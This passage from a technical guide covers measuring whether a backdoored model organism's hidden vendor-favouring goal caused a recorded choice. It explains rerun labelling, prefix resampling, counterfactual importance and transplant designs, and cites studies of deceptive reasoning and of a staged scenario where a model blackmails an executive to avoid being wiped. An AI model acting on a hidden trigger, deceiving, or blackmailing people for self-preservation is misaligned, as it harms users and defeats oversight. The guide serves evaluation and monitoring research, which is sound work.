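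Adding an agency to other prompts can't establish that trace A's choice depended on the agency. But if doing so switches many choices from a rival to Norvane, the effect on trace A's prompt is unlikely to be an accident of its wording. If it never does, the tester should look again at what else changed when the agency was removed from trace A's prompt.

### The CREDIT labelling rule

The closest measured case of labelling individual answers by rerunning prompts comes from research on user suggestions, with no implanted goal involved. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, wanted models to state at the end of an answer whether they had relied on information in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user. Their training method, CREDIT, needs to know when a suggestion really made a difference. It takes one answer given with the suggestion, removes the suggestion,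 samples four new answers and applies this rule:

- The suggestion was influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the four reruns does.
- It was not influential if at least three reruns match it, or if the original answer doesn't.
- If the original answer matches and exactly two reruns do, the case stays unscored.

Unscored cases are rare, at 1% to 6% of user suggestions depending on the model and the set of questions.

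Zhou and colleagues simulated new reruns to estimate how much the labels depend on chance. For each case, they used the number of matching reruns to draw a plausible underlying rate, simulated four reruns at that rate, and applied the rule again. Between 97% and 98% of labels stayed the same. That figure includes answers that disagree with the suggestion, whose labels can't change in the simulation because the rule always counts them as "not influential". Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, about 95% of labels stayed the same, which is the better guide for traces that end in the target action.

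The simulation accounts only for random variation in sampling, so it would not reveal errors by the judge model, which decides whether an answer matches the suggestion. To check for those errors, two people labelled 100 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. One person's labels matched the verdicts on 89 answers and the other's on 99. The two people agreed with each other on 88 answers, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 88.

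Annotators also reviewed 100 cases in which a trained model had wrongly reported whether it relied on the information, and they questioned the CREDIT label in 8. In 5 of these, the rerun gave the same answer in different words or at a different level of detail, such as "rain" for "raindrops". The judge missed the match, so the label wrongly marked the information as influential. All 100 cases came from the model's errors, so 8% is probably higher than the rate among labels in general.

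Labels from a single rerun match those from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on influential and non-influential cases, and chance is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues call this figure optimistic because the single rerun is one of the four that produced the label. Better evidence comes from training a model on labels from one rerun. The model's own reports reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.86 when it was trained on labels from four, a difference within the noise.

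### Why four reruns are enough there

After four reruns without a hit, the untriggered rate could still be as high as 0.53, by the confidence limit from the previous section. That limit is calculated without assuming that some rates are more common than others. But on trivia questions, most rates are close to 0 or 1, because the model usually either has learned an answer or hasn't.

Among one trained model's 1,376 scored answers that agreed with the information supplied, none of the four reruns matched in 558 cases and all four matched in 646. Together these make up seven in eight cases, and a stricter rule that accepts only them barely changes the study's results.

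Zhou and colleagues also sampled eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it on a separate set of questions. The suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by an average of 82 percentage points where an untrained model's answer had counted as influenced under the rule, and by 7 to 9 points where it had not.

Results from trivia prompts may not carry over to the Norvane prompts. Trace B's prompt has an untriggered rate of 0.6. At that rate, the CREDIT rule would label a Norvane choice "influential" 18% of the time and "not influential" just under half the time, and would otherwise leave it unscored. Trace B's result could therefore depend only on which four reruns the tester happened to draw.

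Errors are harder to notice when some prompts have low untriggered rates and others have moderate ones. Suppose that half of a developer's prompts have an untriggered rate of 0.02 and the other half 0.3, and that every recorded trace ends in Norvane. The rule would label nearly every trace from the first half "influential", and 65% of those from the second. About 40% of the "influential" labels would then come from prompts on which the organism chooses Norvane 30% of the time even without the trigger.

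The rule is also weak when the target action is rare, because it uses the single recorded answer instead of measuring the triggered rate. If an organism takes the action in 10% of triggered runs and 5% of untriggered ones, the rule will label a trace that contains the action "influential" 99% of the time, although the attributable share is only 50%.

Before relying on four reruns, a tester should take perhaps 50 prompts that resemble the ones to be labelled, run each about 30 times with and without the trigger, and look at how the rates are spread. An average can hide this spread. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports how often its organisms show their trained quirks on 435 trigger prompts and 1,000 control prompts, with one generation per prompt. A 70% rate in such a test could mean that the organism shows the quirk every time on 70% of the prompts, or 70% of the time on every prompt.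 Four reruns would work much better in the first case. The control prompts also can't provide an untriggered rate for a particular trace, because they are general prompts and not edited copies of the triggered ones.

An average rate close to 0 or 1 is more informative, because most prompts must then have rates close to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer factual questions and follow a user's wrong suggestion when a secret phrase comes first. With the phrase, a model whose backdoor works follows the suggestion almost every time. Without it, the models answer about 88% of questions correctly, so they can follow wrong suggestions on at most about 12% on average. A few reruns per prompt might be enough in this case, although the models could still often follow wrong suggestions on a handful of questions without the phrase. In purchasing,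 the prompts to worry about are those with several bids of similar quality.

### Labels from a single greedy flip

Another rule needs less compute because it uses only two runs. Greedy decoding (running a model at temperature zero) in principle always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, generate one greedy answer with a hint and one without. The label is positive if adding the hint changes the answer to the hinted one.

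The researchers fine-tuned small Llama models to exploit hints, which makes these models closer to model organisms than the ones in the CREDIT study. After this training, the version that writes out its reasoning solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems without a hint and 99% with one.

The monitors in that study also read greedy outputs, so each label describes the output that the monitor sees. Most recorded traces are sampled, however, and a greedy pair then describes two runs other than the recorded one. Suppose a single token decides between Norvane and one rival, and the agency raises Norvane's probability from 0.45 to 0.55. The greedy answer flips, although the attributable share is only 18%. On trace B's prompt, the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the greedy answer doesn't flip, although at least a third of the Norvane choices depend on the agency. Repeating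 the greedy runs would give the same labels, which could easily be mistaken for reliability.

Ferreira and colleagues made another choice worth copying by using the correct answer as the hint. Their models would rarely have reached a randomly chosen wrong answer without help, so with wrong hints the label would be positive almost exactly when the answer matched the hint. A monitor could then score well without reading any reasoning. Zhou and colleagues measured the same effect. Checking only whether the answer matches the suggestion gives a balanced accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99 when the suggestions are wrong, but only 0.53 to 0.58 for their two Qwen models when the suggestions are correct.

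*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests ordinary models with planted cues, labels a case positive if the cue flips the model's answer and negative if the cue agrees with the answer the model gives to a neutral prompt. It excludes cases in which the model resists the cue, so a monitor gains little from checking whether the answer agrees with the cue.

For Norvane, this complicates the advice to collect prompts on which its bid is plainly worse. Those prompts give reliable positives, but a monitor trained on them alone could succeed by flagging every choice of Norvane. The dataset also needs triggered prompts on which the organism would choose Norvane almost every time even without the agency. Four reruns are enough to label both kinds well, and the dataset can leave out prompts like trace B's.

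### How a swap can mislead

Some errors remain however many times the tester reruns the prompt.

**The trigger carries real information.** Suppose government buyers must use a vendor with a certain security certificate, and only Norvane has one. Any competent assistant would then choose Norvane for the agency and a cheaper rival for the retail chain. The attributable share would be close to 100% even if the implanted goal did nothing. To check for this, the tester can write the certificate requirement into both versions of the prompt. If the organism now chooses Norvane for the retail chain as well, the requirement was probably the reason. If it still chooses the rival, the buyer's identity matters in some other way, possibly through another purchasing rule the tester hasn't thought of. A control model given the same prompt is a better test, because it would respond to those rules too.

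**The trigger is spread through an agent's history.** Zhou and colleagues warn that rerunning assumes the tester can remove the information without changing the task. That is easy with a user's suggestion, but often not with a system prompt, a tool's output or earlier turns of a conversation. For example, a purchasing agent may have opened the account and read the contract of the agency that triggers its goal before choosing a vendor. Deleting the agency from the first message leaves it in the account and the contract. If the tester edits only one place at a time, the agency may seem to have no effect, because each remaining mention is enough to trigger the goal.

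Editing every mention can make the agent's history inconsistent. The agent may have opened the contract only because the buyer was an agency, and that step makes no sense if the buyer is a retail chain. Restarting the whole episode in a simulated environment where every file names the new buyer is cleaner. The result then includes the agency's influence on earlier steps, such as which vendors the agent looked up, so it doesn't show whether the final choice depended on the agency once those steps had been taken.

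**The goal also affects behaviour without its trigger.** *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message. The paper scored how closely the resulting misbehaviour was tied to the trigger, with higher scores meaning a closer tie. Plain fine-tuning scored 19.9 on average over four triggers, and only 8.2 when the trigger was a string of numbers. A modified training method that preserved the model's default persona raised the scores to between 56.6 and 65.4, while misbehaviour with the trigger present stayed about the same.

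In a leaky organism, the goal may have been active even when the untriggered rate is high, so a developer who took a high rate to mean the goal was inactive would label many positive traces as negative.

**The replacement can be a partial trigger, which lowers the attributable share.** If the goal is active in 90% of runs with the original trigger, 30% with a museum in its place and none with the retail chain, the attributable share is 67% using the museum and 100% using the retail chain. Reading the training recipe won't always reveal such a replacement, because models also pick up triggers that nobody intended. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes backdoor-like misbehaviour that a model learned incidentally from its training data.

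The replacement can also make the attributable share too high. If it is a company known for refusing to deal with Norvane, the organism will avoid Norvane for a reason unrelated to the missing agency.

Using several unrelated replacements, such as a retail chain, a farm and a private individual, makes both errors easier to spot. The tester should choose in advance which replacement will provide the main untriggered rate, and report the rates for all of them. Picking the replacement with the lowest rate afterwards would exaggerate the dependence on the trigger, as does keeping only the prompts with the largest gaps.

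## Resampling from points inside the trace

Rerunning the whole prompt gives the same score to every trace with the same prompt and action. Resampling from a prefix of the trace can distinguish these traces because it uses their own text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied this idea to GPT-3.5, looking for single tokens that change the outcome. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) split reasoning traces into sentences instead, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps.

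The measurements below all come from models with no implanted goal, in experiments with maths problems, planted hints and staged dilemmas.

### The procedure

1. Split the trace into sentences and choose where to cut it. Include a cut before the first sentence, so that one set of runs has no prefix at all.
2. At each cut, give the organism the original prompt followed by the prefix, placed as if the organism had just written it. Generate perhaps 50 continuations, all the way to the final action, with the sampling settings that produced the trace.
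3. Score every continuation with the rule already written for the target action.
4. Plot the share that end in the target action against the position of the cut.

Forcing the organism to answer immediately at each cut takes less compute than resampling the rest of the trace, but it misleads, as Bogdan and colleagues explain after trying it. A sentence can be necessary for an answer even though the model always writes it late, and an answer forced earlier shows what the model would guess without that sentence. For example, if the assistant always compares prices near the end, an answer forced halfway through leaves out the comparison.

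### Reading the curve

Before running anything, the tester knows roughly where the curve for trace A starts and ends. With no prefix, the rate is p1, the triggered rate of 0.9. With the whole trace as the prefix, the rate is close to 1, because the trace ended in Norvane. The curve therefore has to rise by about 1 − p1, whatever made the organism choose Norvane.

The rate climbs because the tester picked a trace that ends in Norvane. Averaged over every trace the prompt can produce, the rate stays at p1 throughout, because it rises in traces that end in Norvane and falls by a balancing amount in the others. An ordinary assistant that chose Norvane half the time on price alone would also show a rising rate in the runs that ended in Norvane.

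A late prefix predicts the action but may not cause it. In a résumé-screening example from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a negative decision 99% of the time, but its causal effect is minuscule because earlier text has already determined the decision. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning typically reaches a stable answer well before it ends, often in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Bogdan and colleagues accordingly ignore everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations give the same answer.

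Where the curve is flat, the sentences it spans didn't change the odds. If it is flat and high, the prompt and the organism's training had nearly settled the action before any reasoning appeared. If it is flat and low until the last few sentences, the visible reasoning hadn't favoured Norvane up to then. The organism may have chosen almost at random at the end, or something outside the text may have swayed it, and the curve doesn't show which. Either way, a monitor would find little evidence in the earlier sentences.

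A jump is more informative because it points to a specific sentence. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for jumps in traces from four open reasoning models. They placed the models in situations where deception would help them, such as bluffing at cards or selling a used car with known faults, but didn't tell them to deceive. They sampled 50 continuations per prefix and called a sentence a commitment juncture if it changed the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. In most traces, the rate stayed flat for long stretches. Among traces that ended in deception, the share with a juncture that raised the rate ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, and the first such juncture came on average between 57% and 67% of the way through.

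Human readers could often see what had changed. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts that stopped just before the juncture and excerpts that included it. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of the excerpts without the juncture and 78.7% of those with it. But the deception labels record actions, not intentions. In a maze task, any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misjudged the route.

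The absence of a jump is weak evidence that the reasoning didn't matter. GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest upward junctures in its deceptive traces, but it also had the most downward junctures in its honest ones, at 71.0%. One would expect this if its continuations were usually deceptive from the start, because the deception rate would then have little room to rise in deceptive traces and a lot of room to fall in honest ones.

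A reliable organism creates the same difficulty. Trace A's curve starts at 0.9, so no sentence can raise it by more than 0.1 unless earlier text has lowered it. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing cases where the outcome varies. Bogdan and colleagues used maths problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A tester who has to explain trace A can't choose another case, and will learn more from a version of the test that also removes the trigger.

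### Jumps that aren't there

With few continuations at each cut, chance alone produces jumps in the curve that look real. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled hundreds of continuations at each position, and most of the roughness disappeared, leaving smooth stretches and a few sharp changes. The noise fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples, as sampling theory predicts.

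If the true rate is 0.5 throughout a 40-sentence trace, then with 10 continuations per cut, about 13% of neighbouring pairs will show a rise of 30 percentage points or more, or about five false jumps. With 50 continuations, fewer than 0.2% of pairs will. Small samples also miss real jumps. Merrill and Srivastava used 100 continuations per cut as a reference and found that 10 located a large jump to within one sentence in 74% of cases, 25 in 88% and 50 in 94%.

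Picking the biggest jump in a trace overstates its size, just as picking the prompts with the largest gaps overstates those gaps. The tester should therefore draw fresh continuations from just before and just after the sentence where the jump occurs, and report only the results from those.

Most runs are wasted on stretches where the probability barely changes, so Merrill and Srivastava search for the jump. They use a binary search to find an early prefix from which deception is more likely than not, then add cuts inside the gap where the probability rises most. This search would find nothing on trace A, because Norvane is more likely than not from the start. Evenly spaced cuts also save runs but can blur a jump or miss it. In Bigelow and colleagues' data, the error near sharp changes more than doubled when the spacing widened from 4 tokens to 16.

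Length limits can produce a false rise even with unlimited samples. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) studied apparent breakthroughs in maths reasoning, where the success rate leaps once the prefix reaches a certain sentence. Each continuation had a fixed token allowance, so the rate could leap simply because the remaining work now fitted within it. Bulut compared continuing from a prefix with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, one held up as a case where the prefix gave an advantage that a fresh start couldn't match. Both models were small, and most of the other combinations had shown no breakthrough in the first place, but several apparently clean breakthroughs disappeared under this control.

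Purchasing runs have the same weakness if unfinished ones count as "no target action". Suppose 30% of runs hit the limit when the organism starts from nothing, and none do when it starts halfway through the trace. If the organism chooses Norvane in 90% of finished runs in both cases, the measured rate would still rise from 63% to 90%. The remedy is to set the limit high enough for nearly every run to finish and to count the unfinished runs at each cut.

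### Counterfactual importance

The height of a jump is a rough measure of a sentence's influence, and it is often too low. Suppose Norvane is a less certain outcome on some agency prompt than on trace A's, and the trace contains the sentence "public buyers need a vendor with a long record". Of 100 continuations that start just before that sentence, 60 open with a sentence to the same effect, and 90% of those end in Norvane. The other 40 open differently, and 30% of those end in Norvane. Overall, 66% of these continuations end in Norvane, compared with 90% of those that start just after the recorded sentence. The jump is therefore 24 points, although the gap between continuations that open with a similar sentence and those that open differently is 60 points.

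Comparing all 100 earlier continuations with the later ones gives 66% against 90%. But most of the 100 contain the very idea whose absence the tester wants to study. Bogdan and colleagues solve this by keeping only the continuations whose next sentence has a different meaning, which here gives 30% against 90%. They define the counterfactual importance of sentence Sᵢ as

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

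Here A is the final answer when the trace keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the answer when the model writes a new sentence, Tᵢ, in its place and carries on. The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over the possible answers a.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.21 without the filter on meaning and 1.03 with it.

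The comparison works much like a randomised trial. All the continuations share the same prompt and prefix, so only the randomness of sampling decides which sentence comes next. The weak point is judging whether two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues use a separate model to convert sentences into vectors, and call two sentences different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the dataset. This rule could count "Norvane suits public buyers" as similar to "Norvane doesn't suit public buyers", so it is worth reading a sample of the pairs.

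For a yes-or-no target action, the signed difference in rates, +60 points in the example, is easier to interpret than the divergence because it shows the direction of the effect. The divergence is also infinite if every run with the sentence ends in Norvane and at least one run without it doesn't, which is common late in a trace. Macar and colleagues use the signed difference for their résumé experiment, where the decision is yes or no.

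### Resilience, and keeping an idea out

Changing one sentence doesn't keep its idea out of the rest of the trace. The prompt still mentions the agency, so an organism whose remark about public buyers was removed may make it again three sentences later and choose Norvane as before. The original remark would then seem unimportant even if the idea decided the choice.

Macar and colleagues measure this persistence and call it resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the sentence's closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they cut the new text just before it and resample again from there. They repeat this until the idea fails to reappear, and the resilience score is the number of rounds it lasted.

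The runs in which the idea has finally gone provide a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

The only change to the formula is that every later sentence, and not just the first replacement, has to differ in meaning from Sᵢ.

Generating ordinary continuations once and discarding those in which the idea returns can make a sentence with no influence look important. Suppose the organism chooses Norvane in 80 of 100 continuations, with or without a sentence praising Norvane's record. In 60 of those 80, it adds similar praise after making its choice. Discarding those 60 leaves 20 runs with Norvane and 20 with a rival, so removing the sentence seems to lower the rate from 80% to 50%. Resampling from the point where the praise returns is safer, because the prefix then includes the choice already made.

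### Stated motives in the blackmail traces

The best-known use of these measures is on a dilemma that Anthropic researchers devised. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. It reads emails saying that the firm will wipe it at 5pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair. The reasoning often includes lines such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation look like the obvious explanation for the threat.

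Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model judged whether each response was blackmail and sorted it into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit threats. They also labelled each sentence in the reasoning by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

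Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, this means that removing such a sentence for good changed the share of any one kind of response by at most about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Sentences that made plans, such as one proposing an email that would make clear to Kyle that his affair would come out, had much more influence. Ordinary counterfactual importance, which doesn't keep removed ideas from returning, had given all the categories fairly similar scores.

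This matters for anyone who labels traces by the motives stated in them. A reader would mark "My survival takes precedence" as the point where the goal became active, yet the model would have threatened Kyle about as often without that sentence. An organism's remark that public buyers deserve Norvane could have just as little effect on its actions. The remark might still help a monitor detect the goal, if it appears mainly when the goal is active, but it doesn't establish that the written reasoning led from the goal to the action.

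The result also doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation influences current models, because they studied only the text, which may not reflect a model's internal workings. They do consider it suggestive, because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to use them.

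Another reason for caution is that every continuation still had the emails about the wipe in its prompt, so removing a sentence about survival left the threat in place. Likewise, in an organism, the agency and the effects of training remain after a sentence is removed. A small effect is therefore evidence against the claim that this sentence carried the goal's influence, but much weaker evidence that the goal was inactive.

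### On-policy and off-policy edits

In all the tests so far, the model writes its own replacement text. Testers can also insert their own sentence into the trace, which is faster and gives them exact control over the wording. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have.

They compared off-policy and on-policy insertions using sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a related scenario, from reporting someone's misconduct, such as sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and chose those with the intended meaning.

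Off-policy sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail or reporting on average. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The researchers also checked how often the text just after an insertion carried on as if nothing had been added:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Reporting misconduct | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
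| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point (on-policy) | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two dilemmas, the model ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. That isn't enough to explain the difference in final outcomes, because most off-policy sentences did change the plan in the next line or so, although the change apparently didn't last. On maths problems, the model instead ignored on-policy sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections to a calculation depend less on context than corrections to a strategy.

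Off-policy text can strongly affect a model's answer when it states the conclusion outright. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein appears more than 99% of the time. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "I must avoid Einstein", followed by an absurd or a plausible reason. Such a sentence names the item to omit, so it leaves far less to interpret than "But I'm not sure". Across 50 of these list questions, the rate at which the expected item appeared fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason.

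None of those models had been trained to dislike Einstein. If a tester writes "public buyers should always get Norvane" into a trace and the organism complies, an ordinary assistant might comply too. Asking the organism afterwards why it complied wouldn't help much. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the absurd reasons in 1% to 18% of cases.

Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a trace, cut the text there and had the model continue. Numerical errors spread to the answer 16 times as often on multistep arithmetic as on easier school problems, and a model trained specifically for reasoning suppressed such errors more broadly. An edit may therefore have no effect simply because the organism could easily work out the answer again.

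For trace A, the tester should get alternatives to a sentence by sampling from the organism at that point. If 200 samples all mention public buyers, the tester has no realistic alternative to compare. The tester can still insert a handwritten one, but the result will reflect how the organism handles text it didn't generate, and a weak effect will be hard to interpret.

### Keeping the prefix and removing the trigger

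Trace A's curve was nearly flat because the agency's presence in the prompt had almost determined the choice before the reasoning began. To get around this, the tester transplants the prefix by replacing the agency with a retail chain, keeping the opening of trace A exactly as written, and having the same organism continue. The curve now starts at the untriggered rate, p0, which is 0 on this prompt, so the text can raise the rate by any amount up to 1.

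Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They kept 40 problems on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each problem, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after every sentence, attached each prefix to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each prefix.

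The hinted answer became more common as the prefix grew. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly influences many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. A monitor looking for one dishonest sentence might find none, because the bias lies partly in doubts the model didn't write down.

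*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal replication on two smaller models, found that the released set of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions, so the original evidence is somewhat weaker than the problem count suggests. On the 28 questions that the two studies share, the original model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time with no prefix and 99% with the full trace.

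The replication also transplanted correct reasoning that the original model had written without a hint. This raised the rate of correct answers from 33% to 91% in one of the small models and from 36% to 84% in the other. The hinted reasoning had moved them towards the wrong answer by similar amounts. Models tend to follow the reasoning they are given, whatever produced it, so a curve that ends near 1 is unremarkable. The important evidence is how early the curve rises, particularly whether it does so before any argument for the answer appears in the text.

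Suppose trace A gives these rates of choosing Norvane:

| Trace A, up to and including | Buyer is the agency | Buyer is a retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| (no prefix) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "Here are the three bids." | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "The rival is cheaper and faster." | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| "Experience on large contracts matters most here." | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| "Norvane has the longest record." | 0.98 | 0.86 |
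| "I'll recommend Norvane." | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The middle column shows little. In the right-hand column, the rate rises from 0 to 0.40 after the sentence about experience, although that sentence names neither the buyer nor Norvane. It is a good candidate for the step through which the goal influenced the answer. The last two rows add little evidence that the goal was active, since most assistants would follow a nearly finished argument to its conclusion.

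### Crossing the trigger with the prefix

The transplant shows what trace A's text does without the agency. The tester also needs the reverse transplant, to see the agency's effect without that text. The organism writes some traces for the retail chain, and the tester cuts these at a similar stage, attaches them to the agency prompt and samples continuations. With the two untransplanted combinations, this makes a two-by-two design in which the trigger is present or absent and the prefix comes from a triggered or an untriggered run.

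The clearest possible results are these, where "high" and "low" are rates of choosing Norvane:

| Triggered prefix, agency | Triggered prefix, retail chain | Untriggered prefix, agency | Untriggered prefix, retail chain | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | The text up to the cut carries the influence, and the agency has no further effect |
| High | Low | High | Low | The agency acts after the cut, and the text so far contributes little |
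| High | Low | Low | Low | The action needs both the text and the agency |
| High | High | High | Low | Either the text or the agency is enough |
| High | High | High | High | The organism favours Norvane at this point in any case |

A trace with the first pattern is the most valuable to a monitor, because the reasoning available to the monitor is enough to produce the action. The second pattern is a warning, because the text up to the cut might look suspicious even though the organism would have chosen Norvane after ordinary reasoning too. In the last case, the trigger doesn't explain the choice, so the tester has to look for an explanation in the goal training or the merits of the bid.

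Real results will usually fall in between. For example, cutting trace A after the sentence about experience might give rates of 0.94, 0.40, 0.50 and 0, in the order of the table. The text alone would then add 40 points and the agency alone 50. Together they would add 94, close to the sum of 90, so there would be little sign that the effect of either depends on the other. With 50 runs for each combination, the margin of error on that comparison is about 20 points either way, so the design can detect only a large interaction.

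Prefixes from trace A and from untriggered traces should both end before the text favours a vendor. An untriggered prefix that has already recommended the rival will produce the rival under any prompt, just as a late prefix from trace A produces Norvane. Using several untriggered traces, with a few continuations each, is also better than relying on one, which may be unusual. This does not apply to trace A, which is the trace the tester wants to explain.

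The hint transplants cover only part of this design. Macar and colleagues moved hinted reasoning to prompts without the hint, but they don't report moving unhinted reasoning to prompts with it. Their results show that the reasoning text carries much of the hint's influence, but not how much the hint would still add late in the reasoning.

Even the first pattern shows only that trace A's text is enough to lead this organism to Norvane without the agency. It doesn't prove that the goal training contributed. If the text is simply persuasive, an assistant with no implanted goal would follow it too. A tester can check this by giving the same prefix to a control model.

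### When a transplant misleads

**The prefix contains the trigger removed from the prompt.** Suppose the sentence about experience had read "Public buyers need experience on large contracts". The prompt would then mention a retail chain while the reasoning still referred to a public buyer. If the organism chose Norvane, it might be because the prefix had reintroduced the trigger, and the tester would be wrong to conclude that the reasoning alone was enough.

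Macar and colleagues avoided this by choosing traces that never mention the hint. That is harder when the trigger is part of the task, because almost any trace about a patient will state the patient's age, and almost any purchasing trace will mention the buyer. One solution is to cut the trace before the first mention, if there is enough reasoning before it to test. Another is to sample from the organism until it writes a similar prefix without the mention, and test that prefix instead, although it is no longer the recorded trace. Deleting the words by hand is the least attractive option because it makes the prefix off-policy.

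**The model detects the mismatch.** A continuation might begin "Wait, the buyer is a retail chain" and restart the comparison. The rate of Norvane would then be low because of this correction, even if the goal had been active in the original text.

Existing tests suggest that models rarely detect changes to their reasoning, at least when the prompt stays the same. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) modified half of a set of traces from four large open models and asked the models which ones had changed. When warned that changes were possible, the models scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. Without a warning, they scored at chance. They also had trouble detecting when a whole trace had been replaced with one from another model.

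When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace had an extra, irrelevant step, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, compared with low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. They also cite informal work in which models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions. A prefix about an agency contradicts a prompt about a retail chain, so these results may understate the risk that a model notices a transplanted prefix.

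A model may respond to a mismatch without objecting to it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes models that explained a similar discrepancy by supposing that the user had changed their mind. The tester should therefore read a sample of continuations and count both open corrections and invented explanations, instead of only searching for words such as "wait".

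A placebo transplant can show the effect of the mismatch alone. The tester keeps the agency but changes a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the delivery city, and leaves the old city in the prefix. If the rate of Norvane drops sharply after this change, a drop after removing the agency is weak evidence that the trigger mattered.

In the reverse transplant, the organism continues an ordinary prefix with the agency in its prompt. It may restore the removed idea in its next sentence, writing that public buyers need experience, and then choose Norvane. The high rate of Norvane choices shows that the agency influenced the continuation after the cut, but it doesn't show that this influence bypassed the written reasoning.

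To separate these possibilities, the tester can apply the resilience procedure to the continuations, cutting each one where the idea returns and resampling from there. If Norvane becomes rare once the idea is kept out, the influence passed through the later text, and a monitor that read the whole trace might still catch it. If Norvane remains common, either the influence doesn't pass through that idea or the idea returned in words that the similarity test missed, such as "compliance needs" for "public buyers". Reading a few dozen of the remaining continuations is the simplest way to find out which.

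## Running a control model on the same prompt

The checks so far have involved only the organism, so they can't show that the goal training influenced its choice. An assistant without that training might also favour Norvane when the buyer is an agency, or follow the argument in trace A to the same conclusion. To find out, the tester runs a control model without the implanted goal.

### The control rate

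1. Give the control the exact prompt that produced the trace, including the trigger, the system message and the tools.
2. Sample perhaps 30 runs from the first token, with the sampling settings and length limit that produced the trace.
3. Score the runs with the rule already written for the target action, without telling the scorer which model wrote them.
4. Take the share that end in the target action as the control rate, q1, and compute (p1 − q1) / p1.

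The tester should also measure the scorer's error rates separately for each model, since it may misread one model's style more often.

Suppose the control chooses Norvane in 1 of 30 runs on trace A's prompt, where the organism chose it in 27 of 30. Then q1 is 0.03 and the formula gives 96%. On trace B's prompt, where Norvane's bid is the cheapest, the control chooses it in 17 of 30 runs, so q1 is 0.57 and the formula gives 37%.

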